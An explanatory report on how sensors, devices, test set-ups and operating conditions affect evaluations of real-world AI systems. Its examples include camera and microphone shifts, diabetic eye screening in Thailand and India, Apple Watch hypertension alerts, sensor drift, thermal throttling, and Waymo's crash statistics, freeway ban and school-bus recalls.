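A similar fix worked on a small chip that runs its model next to the camera. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) describes a camera whose pictures covered only a narrow range of greys, unlike the images the model was trained on. When the researchers reduced dashcam images to the same contrast, accuracy fell to 47.7% on one test and 67.0% on another. A contrast-stretching circuit raised both to about 78% and added an estimated 0.15 milliseconds per image. Photographs sent from a PC bypass the circuit because it slightly lowers accuracy on pictures that already have full contrast. An evaluator who loads test photographs from a PC would therefore test the model without the circuit that processes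 the camera's own pictures.

### How the test set-up affects the result

Testing a model with a real camera includes the effects of optics and exposure, but the results then also depend on the laboratory set-up. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced ImageNet-ES Diverse, a benchmark of printed ImageNet pictures photographed under different lighting and camera settings. The paper also proposed Lens, a method that chooses the exposure at which the model's confidence is highest.

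Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, took 20 of the benchmark's source pictures and photographed them again in four ways. They varied only the size of the print and the camera's zoom, and ran the same 12 model configurations on everything. The figures are average accuracy in per cent:

| Set-up | Auto exposure | Lens | Random exposure | Best exposure for each picture |
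|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 28.4 | 49.0 | 19.8 | 74.6 |
| Small print | 53.9 | 52.3 | 31.2 | 79.2 |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9 | 59.5 | 37.4 | 81.3 |
| Large print | 86.3 | 85.1 | 56.4 | 94.7 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6 | 87.0 | 58.9 | 95.8 |

With the camera on auto exposure, printing the images larger raised accuracy by 32 points, so much of the test's apparent difficulty came from the small print size. The small prints used 600 pixels per inch, so a picture 500 pixels wide would be about 2 centimetres across, compared with 13 centimetres for the large prints. The cause of the even lower scores on the original benchmark is less clear, because its camera and lighting also differed.

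Lens beat auto exposure by about 20 points on the original benchmark but was slightly behind it in all four new set-ups. With 20 pictures, a gap of one or two points means little, but the large advantage had disappeared, and it did not return in a pilot with four real objects (a model dog, two cars and a frog). Judging by the last column, better exposure control could still help, but that column overstates the likely gain because it uses whichever of 27 exposures works best for each picture and model. Choosing that exposure requires knowing the right answer, so the result also includes lucky guesses.

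### Swapping the camera or microphone

The cleanest way to isolate a device's effect is to record the same thing with two devices. *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026) used photographs of 103 water samples, taken with a Samsung and a Huawei phone, to measure turbidity, or cloudiness. The model was fitted to the Samsung images only. When it sorted samples by a turbidity threshold, its accuracy was 73.8% on Samsung images and 72.8% on Huawei images, a difference of one sample.

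That result depended on giving the model the whole image. A version given only a crop around the target did about as well on the Samsung but much worse on the Huawei. The phones' results also differed more in very cloudy water. In clear water, below 1 turbidity unit (NTU), the average error rose from 0.36 to 0.47 NTU.

Sound models can lose far more accuracy when the recording device changes. In *Mic Drop*, Dileep, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise the type of place where a recording was made. They trained the models on recordings from one device and tested them on recordings from five others, two real and three simulated.

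| Model | Training device | Two real devices | Average of all five other devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaSST (larger) | 82.5% | 66.0% and 70.2% | 62.8% |
| MobileNetV3 (smaller) | 83.0% | 53.5% and 72.0% | 49.3% |

The two models performed similarly on the training device, but on other devices the smaller one was over 13 points worse on average. A buyer who saw only the training-device results might choose the smaller model because it runs faster. Adapting the larger model with unlabelled recordings from each new device raised its average to 74.9%, so a company can sometimes recover part of the loss without labelling new data.

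The effect of a new camera can also depend on what the model is trained to detect. In *From Canon to Nikon*, Tang (2026) trained classifiers on retinal photographs from a Canon camera in Brazil and tested them on photographs from a Nikon. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random image with the disease than to a random image without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

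For diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, the score was 0.940 on Canon images and 0.946 on Nikon images. For haemorrhage (bleeding), it fell from 0.804 on Canon to 0.569 on Nikon, though the margins of error were wide. The two sets of images came from different patients, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the camera. Graders also judged 18.6% of Nikon images inadequate, against 8.8% of Canon images, mostly because the picture did not cover the right area of the eye.

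The choice of classifier had a large effect in the full results for grading the severity of retinopathy, although Tang concluded that it mattered less than the camera. Scores measure agreement with specialists, and 1 is perfect agreement. The classifier that did best in validation on Canon images scored 0.692 on the Canon test and 0.527 on the Nikon test. Another standard type of classifier scored 0.662 on Canon and 0.716 on Nikon, so it would have been the better choice for a clinic with a Nikon camera.

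### Diabetic eye screening in Thailand

The best-known field study of this problem is *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that used a Google model to detect diabetic retinopathy from retinal photographs. Before the clinics had the model, nurses emailed batches of photographs to an eye doctor and usually waited one to two weeks for results.

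Google's diabetic blindness AI rejected photographs below a quality threshold to protect its accuracy. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. Clinics told those patients to see a specialist on another day, which was hard for people without a car or time off work. Some of the rejected photographs looked healthy to the nurses. The cameras in the national screening programme also varied, with resolutions between 2 and 18 megapixels, according to *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*.

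The internet connection added another delay, because the model ran in the cloud and each photograph took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only 10 of them in the first two hours.

Rejecting a poor photograph is safer than guessing, but accuracy on the accepted photographs then covers only some of the patients. If a model detects 90% of disease cases in the photographs it accepts but rejects 20% of all photographs, it finds 72% of all cases at the first visit, assuming disease is equally common in both groups. Patients whose photographs were rejected must make a second trip for any disease to be found.

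*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports good results from a later field study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For retinopathy that threatened sight, the system's sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detected) was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked every image. Its specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly cleared) was 95.4%, almost the same as the specialists' 95.5%. The trial excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph. Of the patients included, 31.5% were referred because of disease, poor images or weak eyesight, so this combined figure does not show whether fewer photographs were unusable.

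*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Yin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a Google system that had screened about 600,000 patients, using a random sample of roughly 1% of them from 45 sites. Of the 4,537 patients in the sample, 596, or 13%, had no photograph good enough to grade. Among the rest, the system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe disease. It classified the few severe cases it missed as moderate, which still led to a referral. The model worked well outside the lab when it had a usable photograph, but getting one remained a problem. A retina specialist commenting on a study of screening in US primary care told MDedge that usable images were hard to capture outside an eye doctor's office.

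### Why wearables are harder to check

A specialist can grade a retinal photograph months after it was taken, but no one can tell a person's blood pressure by looking at a smartwatch's pulse signal. Checking the watch's accuracy therefore requires a separate blood pressure measurement at about the same time. One reading isn't enough, because blood pressure varies over the day and can be higher in a doctor's office than at home. In ordinary use, people who get a high blood pressure alert may check it with a cuff, but those who get no alert have little reason to. The company can therefore learn about some false alerts but is unlikely to learn about missed cases.

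The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the Apple Watch's hypertension notifications in September 2025. According to Apple (2025), the watch records 60 seconds of the pulse signal about every two hours and uses only recordings from when the wearer was awake and sitting still. A model scores each recording for signs of hypertension, but the watch does not measure blood pressure. It averages the scores over 30 days and sends an alert if the average exceeds a threshold.

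This design turns some bad data into missing data. The watch discards signals distorted by movement, so a restless wearer contributes fewer recordings. Averaging also reduces random noise, but not a constant error, such as one from a strap that is loose all month.

To validate the feature, Apple had people without a hypertension diagnosis wear the watch and measure their blood pressure with a cuff at home twice a day for 30 days. Of 2,229 participants, 1,863 provided usable data.

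| Average cuff result | People | Got an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 970 | 46 (4.7%) |
| Elevated, but not hypertension | 308 | 53 (17.2%) |
| Stage 1 hypertension | 304 | 90 (29.6%) |
| Stage 2 hypertension | 281 | 151 (53.7%) |

Overall sensitivity was 41.2% and specificity 92.3%. Apple chose the threshold to keep false alerts low, which meant missing most people with hypertension. More than half of the 99 false alerts went to people with elevated blood pressure, who may benefit from a check anyway.

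The sensitivity figure depends on how severe the cases are, by the same weighted average that applies to day and night images. About half of the hypertensive participants had stage 1. In a population where 80% did, sensitivity would be

$$0.8 \times 29.6\% + 0.2 \times 53.7\% = 34.4\%$$

Apple found no clinically meaningful difference by skin tone after adjusting for factors such as age and weight, but that comparison includes only people with usable data. People with the two darkest skin types made up 15.1% of those enrolled and 12.2% of those analysed. These shares imply that about 68% of them provided usable data, compared with 86% of everyone else. The sensor may not be the reason, since Apple also excluded people with too few cuff readings or major breaches of the study's rules. The table of participants also has at least one error, because its percentages would put more women in the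 analysis than in the whole study. Even so, a wearable's validation should report both accuracy and missing data by skin tone.

### Why most alerts can be wrong when the disease is rare

A person who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. This probability, the positive predictive value (PPV), depends on how common the condition is as well as on the test. With sensitivity $Se$, specificity $Sp$ and a share $p$ of people who have the condition,

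$$PPV = \frac{Se \times p}{Se \times p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)}$$

Suppose a watch detects a heart condition with 98% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Developers often recruit many ill people for a study, because they would otherwise need far more participants to measure sensitivity. The watch then goes on sale to the public, and 0.5% of its wearers have the condition.

| Per 10,000 people | Study group, half ill | Public, 0.5% ill |
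|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 5,000 | 50 |
| Correct alerts | 4,900 | 49 |
| False alerts | 50 | About 100 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 99% | 33% |

The watch performs equally well in both groups. But almost everyone in the public group is healthy, so even a 1% false-alert rate produces twice as many false alerts as correct ones, and only 33% of alerts are correct. That may be good enough if the next step is a cheap, harmless test and wearers do not start to ignore the alerts.

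Google's system in India shows the same effect in practice. Of the patients whom Brant and colleagues checked, 3.7% had severe disease. The system's sensitivity and specificity were both above 96%, but 50.7% of the patients it flagged had severe disease (the positive predictive value, or PPV). Of the patients it cleared, 99.9% were free of severe disease.

For the hypertension notifications, 71% of the alerts in Apple's study were right, because 31% of the participants had hypertension. In February 2026, University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability* (2026) reported estimates for US adults who do not know of any hypertension:

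| Group | Chance of hypertension beforehand | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |

An alert is more likely to be correct for an older wearer, but the absence of one is less reassuring, because a third of people over 60 who get no alert would still have hypertension.

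People with hypertension are 5.35 times as likely to get an alert as people without it, a likelihood ratio that AAFP's *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* also gives. A 14% chance of hypertension before an alert means odds of 0.14 to 0.86, or 0.163. Multiplying by 5.35 gives odds of 0.87 after an alert, which is a probability of about 47%. These estimates are projections from one validation study and survey data, and nobody has yet counted how many real users' alerts were right. They also simplify by using one ratio for every group, since Apple found lower sensitivity and higher specificity in people under 60.

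### Gradual drift in fixed sensors

Sensors in factories, water plants and weather stations may run for years, and their readings can shift as dirt builds up, lamps fade and electronic parts age. The National Academies chapter calls detecting these shifts a major challenge. A small, steady error can have a large effect if the system compares readings with a threshold.

Suppose a river station uses an optical sensor to measure turbidity and sounds an alarm above 5 NTU. When the water is normal, readings from a clean sensor average 3 NTU and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 NTU. A film of algae then grows on the sensor and raises the readings by another 0.05 NTU each week.

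| Weeks since cleaning | Added error | Share of normal readings that trigger an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 0.5 NTU | 6.7% |
| 20 | 1.0 NTU | 15.9% |

The sensor's error grows each week by a twentieth of the normal variation, too little to notice from one week to the next. After 20 weeks, though, the false alarm rate has risen sevenfold. If technicians clean the sensor every 20 weeks, the rate averages 7.5% over the cycle, but a test just after cleaning would give 2.3%. An evaluator therefore needs to know when technicians last cleaned the sensor, or should test at several points between cleanings.

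Drift that lowers a sensor's readings is more dangerous than drift that raises them because it hides real events. If a sensor loses 1% of its signal each month, a true level of 5.5 NTU reads as 4.9 after a year and triggers no alarm. A model trained on old data from the same station may not detect the drift, since cleaner water would also lower the readings. Testing the sensor on a sample of known turbidity shows whether it has drifted.

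### Heat, battery, memory and missed deadlines

Phones, watches and small cameras usually have no fan. Their processors heat up under load, and near a set temperature the device slows the processor to protect it, which engineers call thermal throttling. A simple formula for the temperature after time $t$ is

$$T(t) = T_{\text{air}} + PR\,(1 - e^{-t/\tau})$$

where $P$ is the power in watts, $R$ is how many degrees each watt eventually adds, and $\tau$ is a time constant that sets how fast the device warms up. Suppose a camera uses 5 watts, each watt adds 12°C, the time constant is 8 minutes, and throttling begins at 75°C.

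| Air temperature | After 5 minutes | Final temperature without throttling | Time to reach 75°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 38°C | 70°C | Never |
| 25°C | 53°C | 85°C | 14 minutes |
| 35°C | 63°C | 95°C | 9 minutes |

A five-minute benchmark would show no difference in speed between the three. On a hot day, the device would have to cut its power by a third to stay at 75°C.

The slowdown affects results when the model has a deadline. A camera that takes 30 frames a second gives the model 33 milliseconds to process each one. If the model needs 25 milliseconds when cool and its speed falls in proportion to power, it needs 30 at an air temperature of 25°C and 37.5 at 35°C, which is too slow. (Real processors often lose less speed than power.) At that speed, software that queues every frame falls further behind, and after a minute its outputs describe a scene almost seven seconds old. Software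 that always skips to the newest frame stays current but drops about one frame in nine, so it could miss something very brief.

In both cases, the model is as accurate as before on each frame it processes, so an ordinary accuracy score would not show the problem. Evaluators can measure the problem by setting a deadline and counting late answers as wrong.

Robots can tolerate some delay if they plan ahead. The real robot arms in Liu and colleagues' tests received a new plan four times a second, and each plan contained 16 steps, or about one second of movement at the speed of the training demonstrations. If the processor produced less than one plan a second, an arm would run out of planned movement, and well before that it would be acting on old images.

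A low battery can have similar effects, because many devices save power by slowing the processor or taking readings less often. A wearable may then have too few readings to produce a result, or may miss a short episode that falls between readings. Testers will not see this if the device is plugged in, and charging also adds heat.

Limited memory can force developers to use a smaller or quantized model, or to shrink the images. The operating system may also close the program when other apps need the memory, which leaves gaps in the record. The effect of shrinking images is hard to predict. In Tang's tests, one classifier's score for age-related macular degeneration on Canon images rose from 0.941 to 0.976 as the image width increased from 224 to 952 pixels. Another classifier, which graded retinopathy on Nikon images, scored 0.527 at 392 pixels and 0.292 at 952. The underlying model had trained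 on images 392 pixels wide, so the larger images had more detail but also differed more from its training images.

A device test should therefore continue until both temperature and processing time stop changing. In the example above, the device completes 98% of its warming in 32 minutes, or four time constants. The evaluator should run the test at the highest air temperature in the operational design domain, with the device in its normal case and its usual apps running, and report results from the hot period separately. Anyone who wants to repeat the test or apply it to another device also needs the full configuration:

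| Part of the system | What to record |
|---|---|
| Sensor and mounting | Model and hardware revision, lens, age, last cleaning or calibration, position, angle or strap fit |
| Capture and processing | Firmware version, exposure and white-balance settings, filters, compression, image size |
| Model and software | Exact model file and precision, operating system, software that runs the model, other active apps |
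| Power and heat | Battery level and health, power mode, air temperature, case, device temperature over time |
| Timing and missing data | Length of the test, processing time per input, late answers, skipped frames, rejected or missing recordings |

Saving a sample of raw sensor data also helps. When the maker releases new firmware, the evaluator can run the same data through the old and new processing and compare the model's outputs. This comparison will not detect a change in how the camera sets its exposure, because exposure affects the raw data itself. To check for that, the evaluator has to photograph a real scene again.

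## What can road data tell us about the safety of driverless cars?

Driverless taxis are probably the best-measured AI systems in the physical world. Their operators must report crashes to the US government, and evaluators can compare those crashes with police records of human driving. Waymo, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, operates in 15 US cities, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). In November 2026 its published figures showed 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That month California banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. The figures can be accurate and the ban justified, because they concern different roads and different kinds of failure.

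### Disengagement reports in California

When a company tests its cars on public roads, a safety driver usually sits at the wheel. A disengagement happens when the automated system gives up control or the driver takes over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has collected each company's disengagements and test miles, but ranking the companies by disengagements per mile could be misleading.

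Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the DMV describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies. Companies choose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies. Suppose one company's safety drivers take over once every 10,000 miles on quiet suburban roads, and another's once every 2,000 miles in a crowded city centre. The city-centre car may still be the better one. Safety drivers told to take over at the slightest doubt will also record more disengagements than more relaxed drivers in the same car.

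The reports have left out simulation, driving on private roads and some activity outside California. Testing and commercial service have also had different reporting rules, and California has since adopted broader rules for safety reporting. A change in a company's figures may therefore come from a change in the rules.

### Federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, collects crash reports under its Standing General Order. The order covers automated driving systems and also driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises. Operators of driverless cars must report any physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, property damage, injury or death.

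The reporting threshold is low. According to Waymo, in 41% of its reported collisions that didn't involve pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers often don't report such bumps to the police, so comparing raw counts would make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

Lin and colleagues also note that early reports may be incomplete or unverified, that companies differ in how much they can find out about a crash, and that several reports may describe the same crash. The reports also lack a measure of exposure, the amount of use over which an evaluator counts failures. A company that doubles its mileage will report about twice as many crashes even if its cars drive exactly as before.

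NHTSA's crash-reporting order doesn't cover dangerous driving unless it ends in a crash. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists a crash report as the reason for opening an investigation. Three months earlier, the agency had begun investigating Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses, and *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives "Media Reports" as the reason.

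### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes the percentage reduction for each type of crash and the number of crashes avoided, from which the approximate counts follow:

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
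| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

These counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault. The expected numbers come from police-reported crashes and estimates of total mileage in the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.

A fair comparison between Waymo and human drivers counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles, whereas a collision between a Waymo and a human driver adds only one vehicle to Waymo's total. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate of crashed vehicles with the 1.9 figure would understate the human rate by over 40%.

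Waymo also adjusts for location. Suppose human drivers in a city have 4 crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. The city average is

$$0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.6$$

If a taxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, human drivers with the same routes would have a rate of

$$0.7 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 1 = 3.1$$

A fleet with 2 crashes per million miles has a crash rate 25% above the city average but about 35% below that of human drivers on the same streets. Waymo's adjustment accounts for location in this way, using many small areas. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but the adjustment cannot account for time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

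The last adjustment accounts for crashes that nobody reports to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so dividing the number in police records by 0.68 gives an estimate of the total. Waymo makes this correction only for the any-injury figure. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

The serious-injury benchmark has no such correction, which probably makes the human record look better than it is. Waymo's count of serious crashes may also be too low, because it counts a crash as serious only if police recorded it as serious in their report. If Waymo cannot get the report before publication, it marks the case as unknown. Three more serious crashes would double Waymo's total and lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

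The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and old cars as well as new ones, so it represents present-day traffic. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo's cars also travel empty between passengers, so they sometimes have fewer people on board to injure. That probably explains little of the result, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

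Waymo's advantage varies with the type of crash. At intersections, it had 15 injury crashes, 96% fewer than the 404 expected from the benchmark. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, 48% fewer than the expected 169.

### How certain the 95% figure is

Three serious crashes is a small number, and chance alone could have made it somewhat higher or lower. Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals for its crash rates with an exact Poisson method, which is suited to counts of rare, independent events. The method looks for the true averages that could plausibly have produced the observed count. An average of 8.8 crashes would produce three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and an average of 0.6 would produce three or more only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by the 58 expected crashes gives

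$$1 - \frac{8.8}{58} = 85\% \qquad\qquad 1 - \frac{0.6}{58} = 99\%$$

The plausible range for the reduction is therefore about 85% to 99%. This assumes the human rate is exact, which makes little difference because that rate is based on billions of miles of driving.

The evidence from a single city can be much weaker. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles without one. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over that distance, and a fleet with the same crash rate would have a 15% chance of having none. The San Francisco Bay Area accounts for 30% of the mileage but more than half of the serious crashes expected of human drivers, so the overall figure depends heavily on that area.

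The interval accounts only for chance, not for a poor match between the two sets of data or for changes in the software. Waymo pools all its driverless miles to date, so a fault that lasts two months in one version has little effect on the total. Waymo also says it has too few miles to report deaths separately.

### Who has checked the figures

Waymo did the analysis itself, although its staff have published the methods in peer-reviewed journals. The company also provides its mileage by area and the identification number of each federal crash report, so outsiders can recalculate the results. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, said this openness would support independent research.

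Recalculating Waymo's crash rates does not check its mileage, because public crash databases don't include it. But Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold to cancel its advantage in injury crashes. An error that large is hard to believe. Mistakes in matching the data on human drivers to Waymo's driving are a more realistic concern.

Insurance claims offer a partial check because they don't depend on police reports. A joint study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reduction was 90% compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. Because Waymo took part in the study, it isn't an independent replication.

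Waymo designed its analysis to comply with the RAVE checklist, a set of recommendations for studies that compare the past crash rates of automated and human driving. Researchers who follow it should match the two groups on crash definition, location, road type and operating conditions, and report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. An increase from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash looks the same size as one from 750,000 to 1 million, but the first cuts the crash rate by 50% and the second by 25%.

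The checklist is a useful standard, but it is not fully independent of Waymo either. Three of its 15 authors, including the lead author, also wrote the study that established Waymo's human benchmarks. Lin and colleagues write that an operator has the best data but also an interest in the result. They do not think operators should be excluded, since nobody could have made the comparison without Waymo's mileage. They recommend openness about methods, outside audits and independent replication where possible.

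### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. The following spring its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, cars passed signs for closed ramps once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding other hazards.

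Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began resuming freeway service on 25 June. All its driverless cars had the update by 29 June. But the recall documents list eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November Waymo released another update to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

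A Waymo then tried to pass Highway Patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The DMV's ban took effect on 11 November. The department said that Waymo's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active construction zones. Before the cars can return, Waymo must show that they can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. The company has also stopped freeway service in other states, but will continue testing with a trained specialist in the car.

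On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. Such recalls are formal safety filings, and the remedy is usually new software. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from incidents involving these lanes, but it had no permanent remedy yet. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November.

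Reports disagree on how many vehicles the November recalls covered. Rivers gives 4,488 for each, apparently the whole fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that is the number in the earlier freeway recall. Waymo and NHTSA have taken several separate actions, each with its own count:

| Action | Subject | Vehicles |
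|---|---|---|
| Recall, December 2025 | School buses | 3,067 |
| Recall, June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 |
| NHTSA query, November 2026 | School buses | 2,895 |
| Two recalls, November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes; manual traffic control | 4,488 each |

The same car may appear in every row, so the numbers should not be added together.

### How the average and the ban can both be right

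An average over hundreds of millions of miles is almost unaffected by a condition that makes up a tiny share of them. Suppose one mile in 10,000 of Waymo's driving involved a closed freeway lane, and that on those miles its cars had serious crashes at 50 times the benchmark rate of 0.21 per million miles. They would have driven about 27,000 such miles, and the expected number of serious crashes would be

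$$0.027 \text{ million miles} \times 50 \times 0.21 \approx 0.3$$

There would be a 75% chance of no serious crash so far. Even adding the 0.3 to Waymo's three crashes would only lower the overall reduction from 94.8% to 94.3%. The 95% figure would still be correct, and it would also be right to keep the cars away from closed lanes. Floods are another such condition. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault that could make the cars slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

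The DMV had to decide whether Waymo's cars could keep driving on freeways while a known fault remained. The cars' repeated entries into construction zones are more relevant to that decision than their crash rate on city streets, especially since two software updates had not stopped them. The people most at risk are road workers on foot in lanes where they don't expect traffic. In effect, the ban removes freeways from the cars' operational design domain until Waymo can show that the fault is gone.

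A fault in shared software can also affect many cars at once. The 13 incidents in April and May happened on only three dates, because every car that met the same kind of closure could make the same mistake. A Poisson calculation that treated the incidents as 13 independent events would understate the uncertainty. As the fleet grows, a single closure on a busy night could involve far more cars.

The incidents don't show that Waymo is more dangerous than human drivers on freeways overall. Nobody was hurt, human drivers also enter closed lanes, and Waymo's published comparison doesn't cover freeways. Some passengers may now travel the same freeways with human drivers, and we can't tell from the available data whether that makes them safer.

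### School-bus violations after a software fix

The school-bus problem began with a software update that reached most of Waymo's fleet in mid-September 2025. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a stopped school bus as being in the way and make it drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 related citations and no collisions. Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

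In December Waymo said it believed its fixes were sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The violations continued, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus was picking up children.

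The fault that Waymo fixed in November doesn't explain this incident. The car had stopped and sent a request for help, and a remote worker gave the wrong answer. A test of the driving software alone could show that the fix worked while the deployed system, which includes the remote staff, still broke the law. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers did no better.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether Waymo's earlier remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the school bus violations NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo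 says it has had no citations since March.

### Testing the evaluation contract on Waymo

Lin and colleagues propose that anyone who uses operational data to compare systems should first write an "evaluation contract" that states the exact claim and the assumptions connecting the data to it. The contract should guard against four kinds of mismatch, all of which appear in Waymo's record.

A construct mismatch occurs when the measured event does not represent the ability being evaluated. Injury crashes are a good measure of the harm cars do, but a poor measure of whether they obey road closures and stop signals. A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody adds nothing to the crash rate, even if only luck prevented a collision.

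An exposure mismatch occurs when incident counts are not divided by a suitable measure of the driving that produced them. NHTSA found that most school-bus violations came after the fix, but the period after the fix was also much longer than the one before it. About eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the end of the update. If the later violations came from 32 weeks of school and the number of cars stayed the same, most violations would fall in the later period unless the weekly rate had dropped by more than three quarters. Growth in the fleet would also add to the later count. The later violations show that the fix did not eliminate the problem, but the fact that they were the majority does not, on its own, show whether the fix made violations rarer.

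Data collected in one set of driving conditions may not show how safe driverless cars are in others. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and the company says its analysis focuses on surface streets, but it does not say whether the 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver include freeway miles. If they do, the comparison is slightly unfair to human drivers, because freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile. The effect on the average would be small. Even if 10% of the miles were on freeways, and human drivers had no serious crashes there at all, the expected number of serious crashes would fall from 58 to 52 and the reduction from 95% to 94%. It would be a much larger mistake to use the 95% figure as evidence about freeway safety.

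The remaining category, capture and governance, covers who records the events and who controls the data. The bus in the Austin case had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms. A district without such cameras would probably record fewer violations by the same cars, so the 19 violations recorded in Austin and six in Atlanta don't show that Waymo drives worse in Austin. Operators have to report crashes, but NHTSA first learned of the school bus violations from the media.

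Lin and colleagues propose the contract but have not tested it in practice. Much of it overlaps with the RAVE checklist, though it applies to any AI system and starts from the claim instead of the available data. It doesn't specify how large a mismatch has to be to matter. In Waymo's case, uncertainty about freeway miles changes the main result by about one percentage point, while the missing denominator for school buses leaves open whether the fix helped at all. An evaluator therefore has to list each mismatch and estimate its size.

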